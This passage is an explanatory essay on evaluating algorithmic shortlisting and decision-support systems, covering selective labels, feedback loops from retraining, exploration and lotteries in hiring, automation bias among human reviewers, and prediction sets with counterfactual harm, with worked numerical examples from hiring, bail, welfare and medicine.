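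To retest, an employer could keep the applications from ten past vacancies, each with a list of 20, and run the old and new models on all of them. If 170 of the 200 names stay on the lists, survival is 85%, with a margin of error of about five points if the names are treated as independent. This measures how much the lists changed but not whether they improved. Checking for improvement means comparing the 30 people who dropped off with the 30 who replaced them, which takes ten hours at ten minutes a file.

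Retesting a model on a fixed set of old cases cannot reveal a change in the population. If a hospital had retested its sepsis model in April 2020 on records from 2019, the results would have looked normal, because neither the model nor the records had changed. To detect the change, the hospital would have needed records of recent patients with confirmed diagnoses, and there were few of these in the first weeks of the pandemic.

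## What is never learned about the rejected

An employer can reread the files of the 30 people a new model dropped and the 30 who replaced them, but it knows how people performed only if it selected them. Researchers call outcome data with this gap selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have returned for his court date. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the system it is meant to improve.

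Suppose the employer in the first section interviews all 150 people shortlisted from its 1,000 applicants and correctly finds that 80 are qualified. It then knows that precision is 53%. To calculate recall, it would also need to know that 60 of the 850 people it rejected were qualified, but it has no record of this. Its records are equally consistent with any recall from 9% (80 out of 930), if everyone it rejected was qualified, to 100%, if none of them were.

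### How retraining confirms the first rule

Retraining the software on the latest outcomes can make its mistakes permanent instead of correcting them. Suppose half the graduates and half the former apprentices who apply for a job would do it well. The employer has interviewed 100 graduates, of whom 50 were good, and only four apprentices, of whom one was good. In a group of four, one or none would be good 31% of the time by chance. The software estimates success rates of 50% for graduates and 25% for apprentices, so it gives all 100 interview places in the next round to graduates. The employer then retrains it and repeats the process twice.

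| | Graduates interviewed so far | Good graduates | Apprentices interviewed so far | Good apprentices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50 | 4 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 200 | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 300 | 150 | 4 | 1 |
| After round 3 | 400 | 200 | 4 | 1 |

In this example, half the graduates turn out to be good in every round, as the software predicted, so each check seems to confirm the rule. The estimate for apprentices still depends on the same four people.

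The opposite mistake would have corrected itself. If three of the four apprentices had been good, the software would have shortlisted more apprentices, and another 100 interviews would have lowered their estimated rate from 75% to about 51%. The employer gathers more evidence about groups it overrates and none about groups it underrates, so underestimates last much longer.

A developer can make the problem worse by labelling every rejected applicant "unqualified". In the pool of 1,000, this would mislabel 60 of the 140 qualified people. A new model that rejected all 60 again could still score 100% on the employer's tests.

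Language models can form a similar habit within a single conversation. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. In each of 40 rounds, the model filled a vacancy from four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, and was immediately told whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success at every job, but the model was not given this information.

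The researchers measured how strongly each player sorted the groups into four kinds of job. A score of 0 means every group was spread evenly across the jobs, and 2 means each group did only one kind. Random hiring scored 0.25, human players 0.84 and the leading models of the time 1.39 on average. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors. The groups usually ended up in different jobs each time the game was repeated, which suggests that the models were reacting to early results rather than to the groups' names. Claude Sonnet 4's choices varied much less between games when it answered without reasoning first, so part of its sorting may have had another cause.

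Repeatedly hiring the same group did not hurt the models' results in this game, because every group was equally good. In another version, each group had a 90% success rate at one kind of job and rates as low as 75% at others. Asked afterwards which group was best at a job, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right about 26% of the time, barely better than guessing. They did no better after 80 rounds. But even a player who spread 80 hires evenly would have seen only five for each combination of group and job, too few to tell 90% from 75%, so the wrong answers may be due more to the short game than to the models.

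### When being selected is the harm

Welfare-fraud detection software lists people to investigate, so being selected is a burden. But outcomes are still missing for everyone else, because a city learns whether people broke the rules only if it investigates them.

Suppose two districts each have 10,000 people on benefits, 5% of whom break the rules. Investigators pick 600 people at random in the north and 200 in the south, and catch 30 and 10. Software that treats everyone else as honest will estimate that northerners are three times as likely to cheat as southerners. If the city then sends more investigators north, they will catch more people there, and retraining will strengthen the pattern. Even in the first round, 570 innocent people in the north go through an investigation, compared with 190 in the south.

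The city could avoid this by comparing catches per investigation, which would give 5% in both districts. But that works only because the investigators picked people at random. If they followed tip-offs, the rates would also depend on how good the tips were and whom they were about.

Until 2021, Rotterdam used software to rank people on welfare by their estimated risk of fraud. The software was trained on the city's past investigations, so its training data included no outcomes for people the city had never investigated.

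Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications for investigation. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data to correct this. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the revised model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city abandoned the project. The bias may have reversed because the developers had balanced the model on past investigations, which may not have resembled the new applications. A pilot also can't measure how many cases the software misses unless the city investigates some of the applications the software does not flag.

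### Estimating the missing outcomes

The simplest way to estimate the missing outcomes without selecting anyone new is to let each selected candidate represent similar people who were passed over. Suppose 200 applicants have gaps in their work history, and recruiters interview 20 of them and find five good ones. Each interviewed applicant then counts as ten people, so an estimated 50 of the 200 are good.

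The estimate depends on two conditions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calls conditional missing at random and strict overlap. The first requires that recruiters used no relevant information missing from the data. If they picked the 20 after impressive phone calls that nobody recorded, the other 180 are probably weaker. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

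Overlap means every kind of candidate had some chance of selection. If the employer never interviewed anyone without a degree, no interviewed applicant can represent those people, however much data the employer has. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap often fails when experts make the selections, and gives the example of offenders who are not eligible for bail.

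Bail researchers found a way around part of the problem. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that over 60% of Americans live in places that use software to assess defendants' risk. No court would release high-risk defendants at random to collect data, but courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release more people than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) recounts how Lakkaraju and Kleinberg, each with colleagues, used these differences to compare algorithms with judges in a method called contraction.

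Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 (15%) miss court or commit a new crime. The software ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk and removes the 200 it ranks riskiest. The court already knows how the remaining 700 behaved, because the lenient judge released them all. If only 70 of them (10%) miss court or commit a new crime, the software has done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people. Comparisons like this showed that algorithms could outperform some judges.

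Contraction can't assess the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge kept in jail. If the judge jailed them because of their behaviour in court, which the data don't record, the software also benefits from the judge's observation. An employer could use contraction if it assigned applications to recruiters at random. But if its most lenient recruiter interviewed 8% of applicants, it would learn nothing about the other 92%.

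Another approach treats agreement between experts as evidence. If several decision-makers consistently reject a kind of case, the software records the missing outcome as negative. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a version of this in simulations with the same gap in the data as a child-maltreatment hotline, where staff learn the outcome of a report only if they investigate it. The approach outperformed the alternatives except in the situation where the researchers knew it would fail. In hiring, recruiters may agree because they share a prejudice, and the software would then treat their rejections as correct.

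### Sampling the rejected pile

An employer can avoid many of these assumptions by examining some of the people it rejected. Document reviewers already do this, and the procedure is simple:

1. After the software has made its shortlist, the employer draws a random sample from everyone below the cutoff.
2. A reviewer judges the sample without seeing the scores, preferably mixed with shortlisted candidates so that she cannot tell which group a file came from.
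3. The employer multiplies the share of qualified people in the sample by the number of rejected applicants to estimate how many it missed.

In the first section's example, a sample of 100 of the 850 rejected applicants put recall between 40% and 76%, so the employer could not tell whether the software found most of the qualified applicants or missed most of them. If the employer examined 400 and found 28 qualified people, the range would narrow to between about 51% and 64%. It could take 40 from each of ten similar vacancies to reach 400, but this would improve its estimate only of the software's average performance, not of its performance on any one vacancy.

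Sampling works better for documents than for people. A lawyer can usually tell whether an email is relevant by reading it, but a recruiter who rereads a résumé still has to guess whether the applicant would do the job well. If the software scores apprenticeships low and the recruiter distrusts them just as much, the sample will seem to contain few good people, and the software will appear to have been right. Interviewing the people in the sample or giving them a realistic work task would be a fairer test, but it costs much more, and even a good interview does not show how someone would perform in the job.

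### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

Random sampling mostly selects people with little chance of success. An employer can learn more efficiently by concentrating on promising applicants it knows little about. Statisticians treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler must choose between the machine that has paid best so far and one that might pay better. Exploitation means using what has worked, and exploration means trying something to learn about it.

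A common method ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate:

optimistic score = estimated success rate + allowance for uncertainty

Suppose an employer has interviewed 400 graduates and hired 40 of them (10%), and has interviewed 25 apprentices and hired two (8%). If the allowance for uncertainty is one standard error, graduates gain 1.5 percentage points and apprentices gain 5.4. Their optimistic scores are then 11.5% and 13.4%, so apprentices get the next interviews.

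If apprentices continue to succeed 8% of the time, their score falls below the graduates' after about 35 more interviews, and the employer goes back to interviewing graduates. The employer makes 0.7 fewer hires on average over those 35 interviews, because the apprentices' success rate is two percentage points lower. If apprentices instead succeed 15% of the time, the employer benefits in every later round.

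The allowance has the opposite effect to shrinkage, which lowers high scores that rest on little evidence. Shrinkage suits an employer making a single choice, which should use the best estimate it has. The allowance makes sense when the employer will hire hundreds more people and can also benefit from what it learns.

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested the idea on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. They built one algorithm that picked applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed, and another that used optimistic scores. They trained both on applications from 2016 and 2017, then compared the algorithms' choices with the recruiters' on later applications.

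| Who chose the interviewees | Share who were Black or Hispanic | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm had no diversity target, but it favoured people who differed from those the company had interviewed before. MIT Sloan calls this an "exploration bonus", which can go, for example, to people with a rare educational background or work history. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, the algorithm still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

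The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues used the weighting method described above, in which interviewed applicants represent similar ones who were not interviewed. They argue that the method works here because recruiters never met the applicants at this stage and saw largely the same information as the algorithms.

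Because the company had assigned applications to recruiters at random, strict recruiters, who chose few applicants, could be compared with lenient ones, who chose more. If recruiters had hidden insight, the strict recruiters' choices should have done better in interviews, but they did no better. Among the applicants the company interviewed, those with high algorithm scores were much more likely to be hired, while recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship with who was hired.

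These checks make the advantage over recruiters credible, though its exact size is less certain. The company interviewed only about 5% of applicants, so on average each interview has to represent about twenty people. The algorithms never made real decisions, and they could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed, so the study did not fully test exploration. Both algorithms learned from this company's hiring decisions, so if its interviewers were biased, the algorithms would learn to favour the applicants those interviewers preferred. Performance ratings and promotion records also seemed to favour the algorithms, but this is weak evidence because Li and colleagues had them for only a small number of the people hired.

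Within the period studied, the exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than that of the one that did not explore. This appears to be a short-term drawback of learning, which may be worthwhile if applicants change. When Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' quality, exploring algorithms learned about the changes more effectively.

Randomness in a language model's output is a poor substitute for deliberate exploration. In the hiring game, Wu and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, but most of the models they tried it on sorted the groups just as strongly. Instructions to be fair worked only some of the time. Adding diversity to the model's assigned goal worked best, and nearly every model except Gemini then spread the groups more evenly than random hiring did. Wu and colleagues warn that this can reduce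 the number of successful hires if the groups do differ, for example in education.

### Lotteries near the cutoff

A lottery is a simpler way to gather evidence about people the software would normally reject. In the pool of 1,000, the employer could give the first 120 places on the shortlist to the top scorers, then draw lots among the next 60 for the remaining 30 places. Because the winners are a random sample of the 60, their results show how good the losers were likely to be, without any assumption about what recruiters knew.

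Suppose that 40% of the upper 30 people in this group are qualified and 30% of the lower 30 are. An ordinary cutoff would take the upper 30, including 12 qualified people. The lottery would select 10.5 qualified people on average, so the employer would have 1.5 fewer on a list that would otherwise contain 80. In return, the employer would interview about 15 people from below the old cutoff. That is too few to prove anything, but after 20 similar vacancies the employer would have about 300 results from each half of the group, enough to detect a difference of this size fairly reliably.

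The employer would not learn much about the rest of the pool from the lottery. In this example, nine of the 60 missed applicants are in the lower 30, and the other 51 rank too low to enter the draw. To learn about those 51, the employer would still need to sample from the whole rejected pile.

The main objection to filling some places by lottery is that it is unfair to stronger candidates. An applicant ranked 121st may lose her place to someone ranked 180th, and she could fairly object to losing it for the sake of the employer's research. Her complaint is weaker if the software cannot reliably tell the two apart, because her higher rank may itself be luck. A fixed cutoff is also hard on applicants whose experience the software undervalues. They could miss the shortlist every time they apply, while a lottery would sometimes let them through.

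If the employer has good evidence that the applicant ranked 121st is better, that applicant is right to object, and the group in the lottery is too wide. The employer can narrow it or give stronger candidates better odds. If each of the upper 30 has a two-thirds chance and each of the lower 30 has a one-third chance, the expected number of qualified people rises from 10.5 to 11. But the employer would interview about ten people from the lower half instead of 15, and so would need about 30 vacancies instead of 20 to collect 300 results from that half.

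## Whether human review catches the errors

A lottery gives a lower-ranked applicant a real chance only if the recruiter who interviews her judges her on her merits and not by her rank. People often accept a computer's answer instead of checking it themselves, even when they could. This tendency is called automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, as when a recruiter interviews a weak applicant because the software ranked him first. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something because the system did not show it, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour that the software failed to mark.

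A reviewer who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement does not prove automation bias. If 30% of doctors misread a scan without help and 50% misread it after software gives them the wrong answer, the software accounts for 20 of those 50 percentage points. Following a system that is usually right can also be sensible. For a yes-or-no decision, overriding the system improves results only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer overrides.

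Employers often defend shortlisting software by saying that a person makes the decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) note that most guidance on hiring software recommends leaving the decision to a person. They cite a 2024 Resume Builder survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

Human review makes shortlisting safe only if the reviewer can see each error, can recognise it, has the time and authority to correct it, and does correct it. In the first section's pool of 1,000, the system made 130 errors, listing 70 unqualified people and leaving out 60 qualified ones. The recruiter can't see the 60 omissions, because nobody opens those people's files. If each of the other three conditions holds 80% of the time for the 70 on the list, the recruiter removes about 36 of them (70 × 0.8³), which corrects 28% of all the errors.

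### Reviewers who share the software's standards

A recruiter can recognise a mistake only if they know or value something that the software did not take into account. Research on gender-balanced shortlists shows how much this matters.

Some companies try to hire more women by requiring equal numbers of women and men on the shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, simulated this rule with data on nearly 800,000 applications to eight American technology companies. In jobs that attracted more men than women, women made up 31% of applicants and 50% of the shortlist, but only 41% of the finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, they made up 36% of the finalists.

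The share of women can fall even if managers treat everyone alike, so bias is only one possible explanation. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, the two groups are equally good on average, and the software lists the ten highest scorers from each. The list then contains the top 14% of men and the top third of women. If scores follow a bell curve, the listed men average 1.58 standard deviations above the mean and the listed women 1.09.

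A manager who ranks people exactly as the software does will also rate these women lower, and she will hire the same people she would have hired from an unbalanced list. If her judgement is unrelated to the software's, the men and women will look equally good to her, and about half of her choices will be women. Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated that the correlation between the software's scores and managers' scores was 0.43 on average. It was 0.49 in finance and accounting and 0.35 in legal and public-relations jobs, where a résumé probably shows less of what a manager is looking for. With a correlation of 0.43, the gap of 0.49 between the men and women in the example shrinks to about 0.21 in the manager's scores.

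For the same reason, a manager who shares the software's standards also approves its other mistakes. In a model where scores follow a bell curve, Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove that, for a given accuracy of the software and the manager, the people hired are best on average when the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. An employer choosing between two equally accurate products should therefore prefer the one that agrees less with the employer's managers. Employers may well do the opposite, because managers tend to prefer lists they agree with, and software trained on managers' past decisions is built to agree with them.

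Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose shortlisting people whom managers are likely to overlook but who are still competitive by the managers' own standards. In their simulations, this brought considerably more women into the final group with little loss of quality. However, the study did not test the method at a company, and the managers' scores are estimates from a model that ranked a candidate the manager accepted above one the same manager rejected only 68% of the time. The model used résumés and job descriptions but had no information from interviews, so real managers may differ from the software more than the correlation of 0.43 suggests.

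### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers can test more directly whether people recognize errors, because they can choose cases with a known diagnosis and give doctors wrong advice on purpose. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. At those rates, the advice would lower overall accuracy if more than about one case in five came with advice from the biased model.

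Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

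Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken AI training. Doctors whose chatbot advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no errors. Both groups received advice, so the trial measures the effect of bad advice relative to good advice, not relative to working alone.

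### Time and authority

Alvarez and colleagues reported that review took one minute per candidate. At that rate, a recruiter needs two and a half hours to read the 150 shortlisted applications in the example. Reading the 850 rejected applications would take another 14 hours, and the employer bought the software to avoid that work.

Hurried review can also look fair when it is not. In simulations, Alvarez and colleagues found that a screener who tired over time could meet a quota for a protected group and still treat equally good candidates differently, depending on when their files came up. An employer that checked only the totals for each group would miss this unequal treatment.

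In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts of hurried human review in war. Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, software that they said listed suspected militants in Gaza as bombing targets. They said the list at one point contained as many as 37,000 people, and that the army accepted it despite knowing that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

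The Israeli army denied the officers' account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers are right, a person approved every strike, but checking that the target was male would have caught very few errors, because nearly all the names on such a list would be men's whether or not the software had identified the right people.

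### The University of Washington experiment

Wilson and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, tested whether people go against biased advice when they can see every candidate. They analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

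Four of the résumés were about equally good. Two belonged to White candidates and two to candidates from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth résumé described experience for a different occupation, to check that participants were paying attention. Candidates' names and their memberships in student and cultural associations signalled race, and all the names were men's. Half of the 16 occupations were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

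Wilson and colleagues simulated the AI advice to control its bias. Participants saw no advice in the first round, then neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order over the next three. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, they copied the average preferences of three real embedding models, including the E5-Mistral model from the LIMIT test, and also used the reverse of those preferences.

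A participant who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose three of the remaining four, so one group got two places and the other got one. The table shows how often White candidates got two places and how often the advice favoured them.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice favoured White candidates | High-status jobs: participants did | Low-status jobs: advice favoured White candidates | Low-status jobs: participants did |
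|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly. With severely biased advice, they resisted a little but still followed it in 85% to 91% of cases, whichever group it favoured.

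Every set of three included someone from the group the advice disfavoured, so even when participants favoured White candidates 90% of the time, each of the other candidates still had about a 55% chance of an interview, compared with about 95% for each White candidate. Without advice, everyone's chance would be about 75%. A real employer with two interview places could follow the same advice and interview no one from the disfavoured group.

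Distrusting the advice only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who rated the advice as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it was severely biased against those candidates. Among participants who called the advice unimportant, severe bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it ran against them. They may have recognised only the stereotypical bias. This fits an earlier study, cited by Wilson and colleagues, in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. But participants gave their ratings after the task, and this part of the analysis was exploratory.

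The experiment also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and the others take it afterwards. The test, which some employers use in bias training, measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status. Taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by up to 13%.

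That figure is weak evidence for bias training. The order of the tasks had a significant effect on how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, so learning about their own associations probably did not change those choices. Wilson and colleagues had hidden the purpose of the study, and a test about race may have revealed it. Participants also made their choices minutes after the test, while a recruiter might take bias training once a year.

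The main result has other limits. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring and had nothing at stake, although those with more experience did not do detectably better. Some were careless, and Wilson and colleagues discarded 345 of the original 2,300 rounds because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the advice never recommended. They discarded another 429 because of a mistake in how often the advice had favoured each group. They call for tests with professional recruiters, and with software that gives scores instead of a simple recommendation.

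A more basic limit is that the four main candidates were equally good, so participants could use the advice to break a tie without making a wrong choice. The experiment therefore shows how a bias can get through human review when candidates are close, as they often are near a cutoff, but not that people would accept a clearly worse candidate. A recruiter filling one vacancy could not detect such a bias, but an employer could by counting who got interviews across many vacancies.

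### Call workers who overrode faulty scores

Reviewers in a real office have done better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse and neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave the software wrong values for some of its inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later compared those scores with the ones the software should have produced. They found that call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

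The call workers had information that the score did not reflect. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so a score that was far too low could contradict something they knew. The participants in the University of Washington experiment had only the résumés, which gave them no reason to prefer one of the four main candidates over another. A recruiter who has a minute for each file is more like these participants than like the call workers.

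The study is weaker evidence about errors built into a model. A corrupted input can produce a score that makes no sense for a particular family, but when a model scores every poor family slightly too high, no single score stands out. De-Arteaga and colleagues also defined a wrong score as one that differed from the software's intended output, so a score they counted as correct could still be wrong about the child.

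### Asking first, explaining, and mixing in rejected candidates

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other designs that make people think before they accept a recommendation. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations of the advice did, but people rated the most effective ones lowest. An employer that let its recruiters choose the design might therefore get a less effective one.

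A recruiter can judge shortlisted candidates independently with little extra work if the software hides their scores and order until she has marked each file. The software then reveals them so that she can review any disagreements. This doesn't help the 850 people whose files she never opens, and extending it to them would make the shortlist unnecessary because she would have to judge everyone first.

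The research that Wilson and colleagues review is mixed on whether explanations help people catch bad recommendations, and the benefit depends on the kind of explanation and the difficulty of the task. When Jabbour and colleagues added explanations to the biased model's advice, clinicians were still 9.1 percentage points less accurate than they were alone. The loss was 11.3 points without explanations, and the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant. Explanations also tend to cover only the candidates on the screen, so a recruiter can read why the software listed 150 people without learning anything about the 60 it missed.

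The employer can help the recruiter find qualified candidates the software rejected by mixing some rejected candidates into the list without labelling them. Adding 20 chosen at random from the 850 rejected increases her reading by 13%, but on average only one or two of them will be qualified. If the 20 come from just below the cutoff, where 30% of applicants were qualified in the lottery example, about six will be. This finds more good people but, unlike random selection, doesn't test the whole rejected pile. With either method, the recruiter knows that the software may have rejected any candidate on the list, so she has a reason to read each file properly.

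### Confining the reviewer to a set

Another approach requires reviewers to choose from a prediction set, such as a short list of likely diagnoses, instead of teaching them when to trust the software. If the set includes the correct option, reviewers cannot pick any of the wrong options outside it and can concentrate on the options in it.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared two versions of a system that shortlists answers. They had 2,751 people give 194,407 answers about 1,200 blurred or distorted photographs, each showing something from one of 16 categories, such as an animal or a vehicle. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the shortlist, while in the lenient version they could also click "Other" and give any answer. The strict version produced better results.

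Letting people choose answers outside the algorithm's set can make them less accurate. Suppose the set contains the right answer for 950 of 1,000 photographs, and people choose correctly from such sets 95% of the time. If they must always choose from the set, they get about 902 photographs right. Now suppose they may leave the set, and do so for 100 photographs. In 25 of these, the set lacks the right answer, and they find it elsewhere in 20. In the other 75, the set contains the right answer, and they would have chosen it about 71 times had they stayed. Overall, they get about 51 fewer photographs right than if they had always chosen from the set.

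The employer or hospital also has to decide how long the sets should be. Short sets are easier to choose from but more likely to leave out the right answer. With 120 past cases for comparison, the method of Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez has 120 possible settings, and trying each of them on people would take a long time. They avoid most of this testing by assuming what they call counterfactual monotonicity: someone who finds the right answer in a set of five would also have found it in any smaller set that still contained it, and someone who overlooks it in that set would also have overlooked it in a larger one.

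One answer therefore shows what would have happened under at least half of the remaining settings. The method tries the middle setting, rules out half, and repeats this with what is left, so it covers all 120 settings in about seven steps. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because the same person cannot see the same photograph for the first time twice. The experiment did support a weaker version, that people are more accurate on average with smaller sets that contain the right answer, except when the photographs are very easy.

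Prediction sets have also helped with a sequence of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing a wildfire. At each step, software narrowed the available actions to a few and the player chose one. Players with this help did about 30% better than players without it, and over 2% better than the AI playing alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI, and the players' choices added a little more.

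These results do not transfer easily to hiring. Participants in both studies saw what the software saw, and their mistakes had no consequences. The call workers in Allegheny County had information of their own, which a strict rule would have stopped them from using. A choice among 16 categories also has one right answer, while a shortlist for one vacancy may leave out dozens of good candidates and still include enough of them to fill the job.

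### Counterfactual harm

A system that raises average accuracy can still make some people's decisions worse. If a doctor would have found the right diagnosis alone but cannot choose it because the software has removed it from the list, the restriction has harmed that patient. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define counterfactual harm as the share of cases like this:

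counterfactual harm = share of cases in which the person would be right alone but wrong with the system

Suppose doctors diagnose 1,000 patients, and the system's sets contain the true diagnosis for 950 of them.

| | Right with the system | Wrong with the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 730 | 40 | 770 |
| Wrong alone | 170 | 60 | 230 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 77% to 90%, but 40 patients get a wrong diagnosis who would otherwise have had a right one, a counterfactual harm of 4%. A hospital that measured only accuracy would not detect this harm.

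A hospital cannot directly observe how often a shortlisting system leads doctors to get a diagnosis wrong that they would have got right alone, because a doctor diagnoses each patient either with the system or without it. But it can estimate this if it assumes counterfactual monotonicity, which means that narrowing the options never confuses a doctor who would have been right alone, as long as the correct diagnosis is still on the shortlist. The system then does harm only when its shortlist leaves out the correct diagnosis. Before using the system on any patient, the hospital can have doctors diagnose a sample of patients alone and count the cases in which the doctor was right but the shortlist would have left out the correct diagnosis.

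Under the weaker assumption, that smaller sets help on average, some doctors might be confused by a good set as long as it helped at least as many others. Only doctors who were wrong alone can be helped. The harm then lies between two limits:

- The lower limit is the share of cases in which the doctor is right alone and the set misses the answer. In the example this is 40 in 1,000, or 4%.
- The upper limit adds the cases in which the doctor is wrong alone and the set contains the answer. There are 220 of these, which makes 260 in 1,000, or 26%.

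A hospital could do little with a range that wide, and Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is often large in practice.

If the stronger assumption holds, the hospital can set a limit on harm in advance. It counts the harmed cases among past patients for each possible setting and accepts a setting only if

(harmed cases + 1) / (past cases + 1) ≤ limit

If there are 120 past cases, a 5% limit allows the system to have harmed at most five of them, and a 1% limit allows none. With more past cases, the choices can be more precise, so a hospital with few records will have to use longer sets than it needs.

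Straitouri and colleagues tested this on the same photographs, which people working alone classified correctly about 77% of the time. Every setting that removed any options caused some harm. There was also a trade-off between accuracy and harm, as the most accurate setting caused more than 1% harm. An organisation that wants the fewest mistakes overall would accept this, but one that promises never to make a patient worse off could not restrict its doctors' options at all. The measure treats all mistakes as equally bad, and an average can hide greater harm to one group of patients than to another. The results also come from one set of photographs, so the size of the trade-off in medicine is unknown. Straitouri and colleagues cite a more encouraging study of Google's software for skin conditions, which gives a short list of diagnoses. Doctors and nurses who used it improved their diagnosis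 in one of every eight to ten cases.

### Starting from the person's own list

The person can also make the first list and have the software edit it. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which an expert proposes a set of possible answers, and the software may remove some and add others. The method is meant to guarantee that the software will rarely remove the true answer if the expert listed it, and will usually add it if the expert missed it.

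Noorani and colleagues prove that the shortest lists that meet both guarantees use one score with two cutoffs, one for answers the expert proposed and another for the rest. Each cutoff depends on the error rates the hospital chooses. Suppose a doctor lists bronchitis, a blood clot in the lung and pleurisy. The software keeps each of her suggestions if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.03, and adds any other diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20.

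| Diagnosis | Model's probability | On the doctor's list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.55 | No | Added |
| Bronchitis | 0.25 | Yes | Kept |
| Heart failure | 0.15 | No | Left out |
| Blood clot | 0.04 | Yes | Kept |
| Pleurisy | 0.01 | Yes | Removed |

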